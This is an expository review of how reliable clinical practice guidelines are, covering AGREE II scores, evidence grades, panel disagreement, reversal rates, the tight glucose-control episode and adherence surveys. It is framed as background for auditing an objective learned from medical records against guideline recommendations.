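AGREE II is the standard checklist for judging how well a panel developed a guideline. It has 23 items in six groups. The rigour group has eight items, each scored from 1 to 7, so the total runs from 8 to 56, though Gomes and colleagues give the minimum as 7. They applied these eight items to 76 cardiology guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Two reviewers scored each guideline independently, and a third settled disagreements. The average total was 29, with no clear improvement over the 12 years.

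The table shows average scores for the 47 guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) and the 29 from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA).

| Item | ESC | ACC/AHA |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic search for evidence | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Criteria for selecting evidence | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Strengths and limits of the evidence | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Method for formulating recommendations | 4.0 | 4.0 |
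| Consideration of benefits and risks | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Link between recommendations and evidence | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| External review | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Procedure for updating | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Total | 24.0 | 36.2 |

The first three items account for 9.6 points of the 12.2-point difference between the continents. Panels for 45 of the 47 European guidelines did not report a systematic search, while 27 of the 29 American guidelines described one. American panels also commissioned separate systematic reviews for nine guidelines. One European exception was the 2022 guideline on pulmonary hypertension, which cardiologists wrote with the European Respiratory Society. It described a systematic review and selection criteria.

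AGREE II measures what a panel reports, so a panel that searched thoroughly but didn't describe the search would score badly. The low European scores therefore mean that an auditor can't check whether the panels chose their evidence selectively, but they don't prove that the panels overlooked important trials. American scores rose until 2018, when two guidelines reached 43, and then fell.

Gomes and colleagues also counted the grades of almost 11,000 recommendations. Of these, 49 percent were in Class I, the strongest class, but only 14 percent had Level A evidence. Another 40 percent had Level B evidence, and the remaining 46 percent rested on expert opinion. Half of the European recommendations rested on expert opinion, compared with just over a third of the American ones. Both societies can read the same trials, so this difference must come largely from which questions the panels choose,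 how they look for evidence and how they grade it.

### Evidence in other fields

Cardiology has many large trials, but some fields have far fewer. *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Valderrama, Gochi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 American guidelines on heart and chest surgery. *Levels of evidence and grades of recommendation supporting European society for medical oncology* (Skelin, Perkov-Stipičin and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 cancer topics. The broadest survey, *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations in US Medical Society Guidelines* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025), examines 309 guidelines from 23 American societies. The societies define their grades differently, so comparisons between them are approximate.

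| Survey | Recommendations | Top level of evidence | Strongest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes and colleagues, cardiology | 10,923 | 14% | 49% |
| Valderrama and colleagues, heart and chest surgery | 714 | 7% | 47% |
| Skelin and colleagues, cancer | 1,823 | 30% | 43% |
| Qureshi and colleagues, 23 American societies | 7,582 | 10% | 30% |

In every survey, strong recommendations far outnumber those with top-level evidence. Even among strong surgical recommendations, only 10 percent had Level A evidence, and half of the surgical guidelines had none. The true figures are probably worse, because Valderrama and colleagues left out seven guidelines that relied on expert opinion.

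The strength of evidence varies greatly with the type of decision. In the cancer guidelines, 42 percent of recommendations on drugs had top-level evidence, compared with 16 percent of those on surgery and 10 percent of those on follow-up. Drugs are easier to test in randomised trials than operations. An auditor can therefore expect better evidence for a recommendation about which drug to give than for one about when to operate or how often to see a patient.

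Cancer guidelines have grown faster than the evidence behind them. Skelin and colleagues found that the number of recommendations doubled between the previous and current editions, partly because the current set covers more topics. The share of top-grade recommendations based on cohort studies or weaker evidence rose from 29 to 37 percent, although that grade officially requires "strong evidence for efficacy". Of the 18 recommendations on gestational trophoblastic disease, a group of rare tumours that arise from pregnancy, 17 had the top grade but none had top-level evidence.

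Outside medicine, the US Department of Education publishes practice guides for teachers. Its panels rate the evidence for each recommendation but do not separately grade how firmly teachers should follow it. In the 2009 guide on pupils who struggle with mathematics, the panel rated the evidence as strong for two of the eight recommendations, moderate for three and low for three, including the advice to monitor pupils' progress. An auditor using this guide could not mistake a firm instruction for a well-supported one, but also could not tell which of the weakly supported recommendations the panel considered essential.

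### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) looked at strong recommendations for which the panel itself had rated the evidence as low in quality. They studied 1,434 American cardiology recommendations and 1,094 from the American Society of Clinical Oncology. The cardiologists had made 200 of their recommendations by consensus, which in this system means they were based on expert opinion and so had low-quality evidence by definition. Of these 200, 115 (58 percent) were strong, compared with 38 percent of the 304 cardiology recommendations that the panels classed as evidence-based but that also had low-quality evidence.

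The developers of GRADE accept strong recommendations on weak evidence in five situations, which Yao and colleagues illustrate with these examples:

- The patient's life is in danger and the treatment may help. Amphotericin is more toxic than the alternative drug for a severe fungal infection, but it might save lives.
- The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established. A panel advised against injecting anaesthetic behind the eye for cataract surgery because drops on the surface are safer.
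- Weak evidence suggests that two options work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper. Antibiotics can treat a stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria without radiation or removal of the stomach.
- Good evidence shows that two options work equally well, and one may be riskier or costlier. Thyroid hormones do not help people with a mildly underactive thyroid and might harm them.
- The benefit is uncertain and the possible harm is catastrophic. Combining two kinds of blood-thinning drug in stable artery disease can cause serious bleeding.

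In such cases the advice may be quite reliable despite its low grade.

Yao and colleagues found that only 26 of the 232 strong cardiology recommendations with low-quality evidence (11 percent) fitted one of the five situations, as did 40 of the 122 in oncology (33 percent). Only four of the 115 recommendations that cardiologists had made by consensus fitted one.

Yao and colleagues judged 89 percent of the strong recommendations based on low certainty evidence in their cardiology sample to be inappropriate. They cite earlier studies that found lower rates, 46 percent at the World Health Organization and 27 percent at the Endocrine Society. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, an analysis of a set of national guidelines, could assign most such recommendations to one of the five situations that can justify them, but no panel had cited these situations. The reviewers had to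 infer justifications that the panels never gave, so some of the variation between studies may come from how generous the reviewers were.

"Inappropriate" is also a judgement about grading and doesn't mean the advice is wrong. One of Yao and colleagues' examples is the recommendation that doctors estimate a patient's risk before a heart-valve procedure and discuss it with the patient. Nobody is likely to run a trial of that, and few doctors would dispute it. GRADE has a separate category for such advice, the good practice statement, which Yao and colleagues did not look for. Gomes and colleagues similarly argue that no trial will ever test whether doctors should look for reversible causes in patients with a dangerous heart rhythm.

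A low grade can also mean that the panel overlooked evidence. In 2024 the European panel on atrial fibrillation recommended a score for estimating stroke risk and cited only expert opinion. According to Gomes and colleagues, an analysis of British national records could have supported a higher grade.

A recommendation based on weak evidence may be right or wrong. A survey of evidence levels would look the same whether experts' unsupported opinions were right 90 percent of the time or 50 percent. Only later research on the same questions can distinguish the two cases.

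Of the 115 strong consensus recommendations in cardiology, 113 favoured an intervention and two opposed one, so a learned objective that rewarded every test and treatment, whatever the patient's condition, would match 98 percent of them. An auditor should therefore look for recommendations against an action, which an objective with a general bias towards treatment would fail. Panels also seem to have somewhat better grounds for these recommendations. Among the evidence-based cardiology recommendations that were strong despite low-quality evidence, 19 percent opposed an intervention, compared with 2 percent of the strong consensus ones.

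### Conflicts of interest

Panel members often stand to gain from what they recommend. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among the Authors of the Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Murayama (2023) used drug companies' own disclosures to examine Japan's 2020 guideline on rheumatoid arthritis and found that all 27 authors had received money from the companies. The payments came to about $3.7 million over five years, and half of the authors received more than about $100,000.

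Guidelines don't always disclose such payments. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, a Danish study, found that 135 of 254 guideline authors (53 percent) had conflicts. Only one of the 45 guidelines they wrote contained a statement about conflicts.

The effect of conflicts of interest on the recommendations is less clear. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review that found favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as common where there were conflicts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.69. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 7 percent reduction to a 69 percent increase. Even a clear association would be hard to interpret, because companies may seek out experts who already like their products.

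Panels handle conflicts of interest differently. Under the *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol*, members with significant conflicts may discuss the evidence but can't discuss the wording of the final recommendations or vote on them. The encephalitis panel told its members about each speaker's relevant interests and let everyone vote. It also barred members from extracting data from their own studies or judging the quality of those studies. This rule addresses a non-financial conflict, since a researcher who spent years on a trial may find it hard to conclude that the trial was weak.

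Conflicts of interest matter for an audit because they could introduce the same error into the guideline and the software. Drug companies pay prominent doctors and also market their products to ordinary ones. If marketing influenced both the panel and the doctors whose records trained the software, the guideline and the learned objective could both overvalue the same drug. An auditor can reduce this risk by giving more weight to agreement on decisions in which no company has a stake, such as whether to turn a patient or remove a catheter.

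### When different panels judge the same question

Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, quoted in *Tools for assessing the content of guidelines are needed to enable their effective use*, a guideline is reliable only if another group of experts with the same evidence and methods would produce essentially the same statements. *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) tested this with three panels of nine experts for operations to restore blood flow to the heart, and another three for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. Each panel independently rated the same set of invented patients from 1 to 9, and the researchers used the ratings to classify the operation as inappropriate or not.

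Pairs of heart panels gave the same verdict for 94 to 96 percent of the patients, and pairs of hysterectomy panels for 70 to 88 percent. The heart figures look excellent, but panels that rarely call an operation inappropriate will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels and 0.52 for the heart panels, which implies that the heart panels would have agreed on roughly 90 percent of the patients by chance. The heart panels agreed much more closely on which patients needed the operation, with a kappa of 0.83.

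When Shekelle and colleagues applied different panels' criteria to real patients, small differences in the criteria had large effects. The share of operations that counted as inappropriate varied by 100 percent, so it could be about twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The share that counted as necessary varied by only 20 percent. An auditor might therefore trust a panel more about when patients need a treatment than about when they should not have it. This is a problem because recommendations against an action are the better test of an objective that favours treatment.

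The six panels used one method and one set of cases, but panels that write real guidelines also differ in their methods. McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues (2007), in *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?*, note that guideline bodies often disagree even when they cite the same trials. The AGA and ESPGHAN both assessed probiotics using GRADE and similar statistical methods. The AGA advised against giving them to children with acute gastroenteritis, while ESPGHAN suggested any of four products. ESPGHAN required at least two randomised trials of a product, whereas the AGA excluded trials in which patients knew what they were taking and gave more weight to North American research.

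This disagreement is milder than it sounds because both recommendations were conditional. Preidis and colleagues point out that conditional recommendations for and against a treatment mean much the same in practice, since both call for the doctor to discuss the choice with the family. They also report that the two societies never fully agreed on any condition, but for most of the conditions they compared, only one society made a recommendation. Such gaps are common. Dayer, Ciocca and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of cardiac computed tomography recommendations in recent ESC vs. ACC/AHA guidelines*, counted ten American recommendations on heart scans for valve disease and one European one. For congenital heart disease, they counted six American recommendations and no European ones. An auditor's choice of guideline can therefore determine whether there is any recommendation to compare against.

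Guidelines disagree more often about how strongly to recommend something than about what to recommend. *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* compared 44 COVID-19 recommendations with reference recommendations on the same questions. Eight had the same direction and strength, 28 had the same direction but a different strength, and eight had the opposite direction, so 82 percent agreed on direction. An auditor should compare a learned objective with the direction of a recommendation and not expect the size of the reward to reflect the recommendation's strength.

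Guidelines made with good methods can still disagree. Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care*, reviewed 26 guidelines on preventing heart disease and rated the methods of 21 as very good. The guidelines gave inconsistent answers to 80 of 124 shared questions, or 65 percent. Most inconsistencies were minor, since Bredehorst and colleagues also counted differences in strength and level of evidence, but 11 questions had highly inconsistent answers. Only four questions had highly consistent answers backed by a large body of good evidence. Three of those four concerned drugs that doctors should not routinely prescribe for prevention, such as aspirin.

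Disagreement between panels limits how well any learned objective can match a guideline. Software that perfectly reproduced one hysterectomy panel's verdicts would match another panel's on only 70 to 88 percent of patients. An auditor who found a 75 percent match could not conclude that the software was worse than a panel of nine experts.

The same figures also put an upper limit on q, the probability that a recommendation is right. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two panels disagree on it, one of them must be wrong. The hysterectomy panels disagreed on an average of 22.7 percent of patients, so their average error rate was at least half that, or 11.3 percent, and q was at most 0.89. If the errors were independent, a match with such a panel could raise an auditor's confidence from 0.70 to no more than 0.95. For the heart panels, which disagreed on 5 percent of patients, the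 upper limit on q is about 0.98.

There is no corresponding lower limit, because panels that rely on the same misleading trial can agree with each other and all be wrong.

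## Follow-up studies of how often recommendations are reversed

Later research can expose an error that every panel shares. Several teams have counted how often recommendations are reversed, and their figures range from less than 1 percent to 24 percent. Much of the difference comes from what they count as a reversal and what total they divide by.

### What each rate measures

For *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019), Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues screened *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices. Of these, 1,373 tested new practices, which can't be reversed because doctors haven't adopted them yet. Another 1,229 tested established practices and had positive or inconclusive results. In the remaining 415, an established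 practice did no better than an older or simpler alternative. Systematic reviews contradicted 19 of those results, which left 396 reversals.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues report reversals in 13 percent of all the trials they reviewed. But only 1,644 of the trials tested an established practice, and 24 percent of those ended in a reversal.

Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, used a similar method on three cancer journals. Of 1,542 trials, 495 tested established practices and 64 produced reversals. Doctors had been using the reversed practices for a median of at least nine years. Haslam and colleagues take the low share of reversals, 4 percent of all the trials, as a sign that evidence supports most cancer practices in use. The figure can't show this, because two-thirds of the trials tested new practices and the sample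 leaves out practices that nobody tested.

Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, compared editions of guidelines instead of searching for trials. They found 129 topics on which a society had published more than one edition between 1990 and 2019. They identified 11 reversals, counting only cases where the newer edition advised against something the older one had recommended and did not replace it with another test or treatment.

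| Study | Reversals | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 3,017 trials of any practice | 13% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 1,644 trials of established practices | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 64 | 1,542 trials of any practice | 4% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 64 | 495 trials of established practices | 13% |
| Gholami and colleagues | 11 | 129 guideline topics | 9 per 100 topics |

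An auditor can't get q for the match formula by subtracting one of these rates from 1, because none of them is the probability that a given recommendation is wrong. The two surveys of trials include practices that no guideline recommended, since a practice counted as "established" if there was proof that doctors used it outside trials. The gastroenterology rate is per topic, and a guideline on one topic usually contains many recommendations, so the rate per recommendation must be much lower.

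A reversal in the surveys of trials also doesn't always mean the practice fails. One of the 396 reversals is regular mammography for women in their forties, which the American Cancer Society had recommended. In a trial of 160,921 women, deaths from breast cancer were 17 percent less common in the group offered screening, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 34 percent reduction to a 4 percent increase. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this as a reversal because the difference was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with a substantial benefit. A better reason to doubt the advice is a review they also cite, which found that screening was much more likely to cause serious harm through overdiagnosis than to help.

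Researchers also choose which practices to test. They may prefer practices they already doubt, which would raise the reversal rate, and they need funding for the trial. According to Haslam and colleagues, companies helped to fund 78 percent of cancer trials over a similar period but only 41 percent of the trials that led to reversals. A profitable treatment may therefore go a long time without a trial that could overturn it.

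Suppose trials test 20 of a guideline's 100 recommendations and show that five are wrong. The error rate among the tested recommendations is 25 percent. For the whole guideline it could be anything from 5 to 85 percent, because the trials did not test the other 80 recommendations.

The original evidence for the reversed gastroenterology recommendations varied. One society had relied on two animal experiments to recommend antibiotics before endoscopy for patients with new artificial blood vessels. At least four of the 11 original recommendations cited randomised trials. In one case, neither edition of the guideline cited any studies, so the panel seems to have changed its mind without new evidence.

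Two of the 11 reversals concern the same drug. American and European panels both recommended pentoxifylline for some patients with severe alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease, and both withdrew their support in 2018. An auditor who checked a learned objective against both guidelines in 2013 would have found two matches, but the second would have added little evidence because both panels had cited the same early trial.

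### Recommendations through successive editions

Following a fixed set of recommendations avoids some of these problems, because the denominator includes recommendations that nobody went on to test. Neuman and colleagues followed 619 Class I recommendations, the strongest kind, from 11 American cardiology guidelines published between 1998 and 2007. The next editions kept 495 (80 percent), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2 percent) and omitted 67 (10.8 percent), according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014).

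Medical Xpress' *Study examines variation in cardiology practice guidelines over time* (2014) reports that panels reversed 0.3 percent of the 619 recommendations, or about two. The rest of the 57 were downgraded to a weaker class. A downgrade doesn't change the direction of the advice, so an auditor who compares only directions would get the same result with either edition.

The evidence level was known for 448 of the recommendations. Panels kept 90.5 percent of those based on several randomised trials, 81 percent of those based on one trial or on observational studies, and 73.7 percent of those based on expert opinion. These figures are the best available evidence that, as expected, higher-graded recommendations tend to be more reliable.

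The link between evidence level and durability is fairly loose, however. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that the odds of a downgrade, reversal or omission were 3.1 times as high for recommendations based on expert opinion as for those based on several trials, and 3.5 times as high for those based on one trial or observational studies. The confidence intervals for the two figures overlap widely. The study therefore distinguishes recommendations based on several trials from the rest, but it doesn't show that those based on one trial or observational studies are more durable than those based on expert opinion. Retention also varied much more between guidelines, from 15.4 to 94.1 percent, than between evidence levels. And a panel can omit a recommendation because it has become too obvious to print, so an omission isn't necessarily evidence against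 the recommendation.

Other researchers have asked how soon whole guidelines go out of date. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle et al., 2001) assessed 17 guidelines published by that US government agency. A related report by the agency (AHRQ, 2002) concluded that almost half should be withdrawn, six needed additional information and three were still valid enough to remain in circulation. The review *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* lists the time to update as four to eight years for these guidelines, six years for a group of prevention topics and three years for a British guideline on obesity.

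An outdated guideline may omit a new drug while its advice about older drugs remains correct. An auditor using an old guideline is therefore more likely to find no relevant recommendation than to find one that should be reversed.

### Advice that nobody tests

A recommendation can go unchanged because it is right or because nobody has checked it. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 COVID-19 recommendations from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England. NICE staff monitored these recommendations continuously and could revise them at any time. Those based on committee consensus lasted a median of 739 days before being updated or withdrawn, compared with 321 days for those based on quantitative studies.

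Consensus recommendations lasted longer than those with quantitative evidence, the reverse of the pattern in cardiology. Nearly all the recommendations with quantitative evidence concerned treatments, on which new trials were appearing quickly, while many of the consensus ones concerned the organisation of services. When McFarlane and colleagues looked only at treatments and other interventions, consensus recommendations still lasted longer, with a median of 354 days compared with 205. Some updates only clarified the wording or fixed a link, so a recommendation that was soon changed wasn't necessarily wrong. The figures show that how long a recommendation lasts can reflect how active research in the field is, as well as how reliable the advice is.

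Guidelines can also keep advice that later trials fail to support. Kotani, Turi and colleagues (2023), in *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials*, identified 19 intensive-care trials, each run at a single hospital, in which a treatment had reduced deaths. Other researchers later repeated 16 of them at several hospitals. One treatment reduced deaths again, 14 made no significant difference and one increased them. Guidelines had initially recommended or suggested seven of the treatments based on the first trials. Guidelines still included five of the seven, even though the larger trials had found no effect on survival. Some of the treatments may have other benefits, but an auditor would be wrong to treat their continued place in guidelines as proof that they save lives.

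Some evidence points the other way. According to *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated*, the panels behind Australia's stroke guidelines have searched for new evidence continually since 2017. They assessed new studies in 43 of 44 topic areas. Recommendations had changed in eight areas and were under revision in six more, while almost two-thirds of the areas had no changes. Lack of attention can't explain why most of this advice lasted, although the panels themselves decided whether the new studies justified a change.

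In cardiology, missing tests probably hide part of the gap between grades. If researchers test opinion-based advice less often, they find fewer of its errors, yet panels still changed or dropped more of it. But some opinion-based advice goes untested because hardly anyone doubts it. An auditor can reasonably give more weight to recommendations that rest on several trials, but can't use a retention rate of 90.5 or 73.7 percent as a value for q.

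### Tight blood-sugar control

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, even if they did not have diabetes before. Insulin lowers it, but too much can push it dangerously low. In 2001, Van den Berghe and colleagues reported a trial of 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive-care unit in Leuven, Belgium. In one group, staff used insulin to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), about normal for a healthy person. In the other, they gave insulin only when blood sugar rose above 215 mg/dL and aimed for 180 to 200. In the tightly controlled group, 4.6 percent of patients died in intensive care, compared with 8.0 percent in the other group.

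Panels responded quickly, and Kotani and colleagues record that the 2004 sepsis guideline recommended keeping blood sugar below 150. Many other professional organisations also endorsed tight control, though some doctors rarely used it because they feared low blood sugar or doubted that the results would apply elsewhere. Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR* notes an early reason for doubt: the Leuven team did not find the same survival benefit when they repeated the experiment with medical patients in 2006.

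The NICE-SUGAR trial, which is unrelated to the British institute NICE, settled the matter for most panels. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, randomly assigned 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals to a blood glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or a target of 180 or less. In the second group, staff started insulin only when blood glucose rose above 180 and reduced it when blood glucose fell below 144.

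| Result | Target 81–108 | Target 180 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood sugar (mg/dL) | 115 | 144 |
| Patients who received insulin | 97.2% | 69.0% |
| Blood sugar of 40 or lower at least once | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Deaths within 28 days | 22.3% | 20.8% |
| Deaths within 90 days | 27.5% | 24.9% |

Tight control led to about one extra death for every 38 patients. The difference at 28 days could have been due to chance, so a trial with shorter follow-up might have missed the harm.

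The two trials contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because the Leuven team compared tight control with a target of 180 to 200, while patients in NICE-SUGAR's comparison group averaged 144. Both results could be right if a middling level is best. Feeding may also explain the difference. Finfer and colleagues point out that their patients received most of their nutrition through the gut, whereas many patients in earlier trials were fed through a vein, which tends to raise blood sugar. A later trial, TGC-fast, helps distinguish these explanations because it used much the same targets as the Leuven trial but withheld early feeding through a vein. According to *Intensive Care Unit Acquired Weakness as a Modifiable Organ Dysfunction*, tight control gave no survival advantage in that trial, which suggests that the original benefit depended at least partly on how the patients were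 fed. If so, the panels erred by turning a result from one hospital into general advice.

Finfer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra deaths came from lower blood sugar, from the insulin itself or from something else. This matters for a reward function, which might penalise either low blood sugar or large doses of insulin. Both penalties would discourage tight control with insulin, but they would lead to different recommendations about a new drug that lowered blood sugar without insulin.

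Between 2004 and 2009, tight blood sugar control was an example of the shared error that worries auditors, because the guideline panels and the doctors who adopted the practice relied on the same trial. Software that learned from those doctors' records could have inferred a target near 100 mg/dL, and a check against the guideline would have confirmed it.

### Matching the guideline's date to the data's date

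Guidelines on blood sugar changed during the years covered by MIMIC-III, a widely used version of the Boston database with hospital records from 2001 to 2012. An objective learned from these records could agree with one year's guideline and conflict with a later one. An auditor can see the change by checking whether each guideline recommends starting insulin when a patient's blood sugar is 160.

| Source of the target | Target (mg/dL) | Start insulin at 160? |
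|---|---|---|
| Leuven trial, 2001 | 80–110 | Yes |
| Sepsis guideline, 2004 | Below 150 | Yes |
| American consensus statement, 2009 | 140–180 | No |
| International recommendations, 2010 | Below 180 | No |

The 2009 target comes from a statement by two American medical associations. They changed their advice because of NICE-SUGAR, as *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* explains. The 2010 target comes from *International recommendations for glucose control in adult non diabetic critically ill patients* (Ichai and Preiser, 2010). An auditor who compared only the numbers would think a learned target of 100 matched the 2010 advice of "below 180", even though a doctor who pursued that target would give insulin to many patients who don't need it under the 2010 advice.

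The sepsis guideline dropped its support for tight control only in its 2013 edition, according to Kotani and colleagues. From 2009 until then, it conflicted with the American consensus statement, so knowing the year isn't enough to tell which advice a Boston doctor was following. Such delays are common. For the six intensive-care trials that guidelines eventually stopped citing or advised against following, the change came a median of nine years after the first citation.

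The right edition of a guideline depends on the auditor's question. To test whether the software recovered what doctors were aiming for, the auditor needs the advice in force when they treated the patients, allowing some time for doctors to change their habits. To find out whether the profession endorses that aim now, the auditor needs the current edition. The current edition, along with any trials published since, is also the better starting point for judging whether the aim is good for patients.

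The curators of MIMIC-III shift each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so an auditor can't sort the patients by year. But the hospital switched computer systems in 2008, shortly before NICE-SUGAR, and the records show which system it used, so an auditor can roughly divide them at that point. The auditor could then infer a separate objective from each part and see whether the preferred blood sugar is higher in the later part.

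If the auditor instead pools all the years, the software may infer a target that no doctor had. Suppose doctors aimed for about 110 in half of the records and about 160 in the other half. Software that fits a single objective might put the best level near 135. That would match the 2004 sepsis guideline and narrowly miss the 2009 range, but both results would come from averaging two different targets.

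The same problem arises outside medicine. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency whose security advice many organisations follow, used to support regular password changes. In 2017 it advised organisations not to require them unless there was evidence that a password had been compromised. People who know they will soon have to change a password tend to choose a weaker one, and then alter it predictably, for example by increasing the number at the end. The 2025 edition of NIST's standard prohibits organisations that follow it from requiring regular changes.

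Software that studied a company's security records from 2010 to 2016 might correctly infer that the company's administrators valued frequent password changes. An auditor who checked this value against the 2025 edition of the guidelines would find a conflict and might blame the software, although the administrators had been following the advice of their time.

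## Observational studies of how far practitioners follow guidelines

The administrators in that example followed the advice of their time, but practitioners often don't. In large surveys of medical care, doctors and nurses followed guidelines in a little over half of the cases where they applied. The rate for a single recommendation can range from 0 to 100 percent, and it affects what an auditor should expect a learned objective to match.

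### Surveys of whole health systems

McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*, telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas and obtained medical records for 6,712 of them. Staff doctors used national guidelines and the medical literature to write specific checks, called indicators, such as whether a patient received antibiotics on the day of a hip operation. Expert panels kept the indicators they considered valid. Nurses checked the records against 439 indicators and found that patients had received 54.9 percent of the recommended care.

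Runciman, Hunt and colleagues (2012) later adapted the method in Australia. Their study, *CareTrack*, examined the records of 1,154 adults and found appropriate care at 57 percent of 35,573 eligible encounters. A companion study of 6,689 children covered 17 common conditions and found appropriate care about 60 percent of the time overall, according to InSight+'s *Managing childhood conditions we can do better* (2018).

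The averages are similar, but they combine very different rates.

| Care for adults | United States, about 1999 | Australia, 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| All care in the survey | 54.9% | 57% |
| Coronary artery disease | 68.0% | 90% |
| Pneumonia caught outside hospital | 39.0% | 52% |
| Regular blood-sugar monitoring in diabetes | 24% | 75% |
| Alcohol dependence | 10.5% | 13% |

Adherence also depends on the kind of action recommended. In the American survey, patients received 68.6 percent of the recommended medication but only 18.3 percent of the recommended counselling and education. *Management of fever in Australian children* reports adherence of 51.3 percent for recommendations about assessment and 77.5 percent for those about diagnosis, with individual indicators ranging from 14.7 to 98.1 percent. *The quality of preventive care for pre-school aged children in Australian general practice*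 reports adherence of 43.3 percent.

Doctors follow advice against an action more often than advice in favour of one. McGlynn and colleagues found that patients missed 46.3 percent of the care they should have had, while the rate of unnecessary and potentially harmful care was 11.3 percent. *Guideline adherence in the management of head injury in Australian children* reports 100 percent adherence to advice against passing a breathing tube through the nose. Almost any objective learned from these records would match that advice, so a recommendation against an action can expose a bias towards treatment only if some doctors are tempted to act.

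Adherence also varied between providers, ranging from 32 to 86 percent among the 39 Australian providers with more than 300 eligible encounters each. Values inferred from their pooled records may reflect an objective that none of the providers has, a problem that can also arise from pooling years with different guidelines.

Both adult surveys lost many potential participants. McGlynn and colleagues had records for 37 percent of eligible adults, and only 44 percent of the Australian providers allowed access to their records. The American participants used more health care than the people who dropped out, so the true rate of missed care may be higher than reported.

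### Averages within a specialty

*Delivery of selected guideline-based care processes in adult stroke rehabilitation* (Aljohani and Alhusayni, 2026) combined six studies covering 547 patients or charts in total. Each study measured a different step in care.

| Recommended step | Patients or charts | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Formal test of memory and thinking | 123 | 82.9% |
| Physiotherapy guideline as a whole | 127 | 70.9% |
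| Community visit within a week of leaving hospital | 46 | 37.0% |
| Help with sexuality after stroke | 15 | 33.3% |
| At least 20 minutes of aerobic exercise in a session | 166 | 18.1% |
| Depression screening with a standard tool | 70 | 0.0% |

The pooled rate was 35.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11.0 to 71.3). Leaving out one study at a time gave rates from 26.7 to 49.3 percent. Aljohani and Alhusayni warn that the pooled rate has little clinical meaning, and it would be useless for predicting whether a learned objective should match the advice on depression screening or on memory tests. Adherence in cancer care varies almost as much, ranging from 23 to 97 percent in the 75 studies that Ismaila, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Clinical Practice Guidelines Adherence and the Impact on Health Outcomes in Oncology*.

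An auditor therefore needs the rate for the particular recommendation, preferably from the same records that the software learned from.

### How the measure changes the rate

The World Health Organization recommends several steps to prevent dangerous bleeding after birth. For *A mixed-methods study of barriers and facilitators*, Braddick, Lissauer and colleagues observed deliveries at a Ugandan health facility in 2014. Atsali, Kaura and Tomlinson (2024) report the results in *Effectiveness of dissemination strategies of maternal clinical guidelines*. In 68.2 percent of deliveries, staff gave a drug within a minute of birth to make the womb contract. They used controlled traction on the umbilical cord to deliver the placenta in 77.3 percent, and delayed clamping the cord in 61.7 percent. They did all three in only 34 percent.

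If the steps were unrelated, staff would do all three in

0.682 × 0.773 × 0.617 = 0.325,

or about 33 percent of cases. If the same careful staff did everything and their colleagues did little, the figure could be as high as 61.7 percent. The result is close to the first figure, so the deliveries don't seem to divide into those where staff followed the guideline and those where they ignored it. Evidence that staff value one step is then poor evidence that they value the next, and an auditor has to check each recommendation separately.

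Full compliance is even lower when guidelines list more steps. In Kenyan referral hospitals, *Quality of care for postpartum hemorrhage* found that staff completed every recommended preventive step in 3 percent of deliveries, though they almost always gave the drug and massaged the womb. Time limits also lower compliance. Bartlett, Cantor and colleagues (2015), in *Facility-based active management of the third stage of labour*, observed 2,317 births in six African countries. Staff gave a suitable drug to 94 percent of the women, but only 76 percent of those women received it in time.

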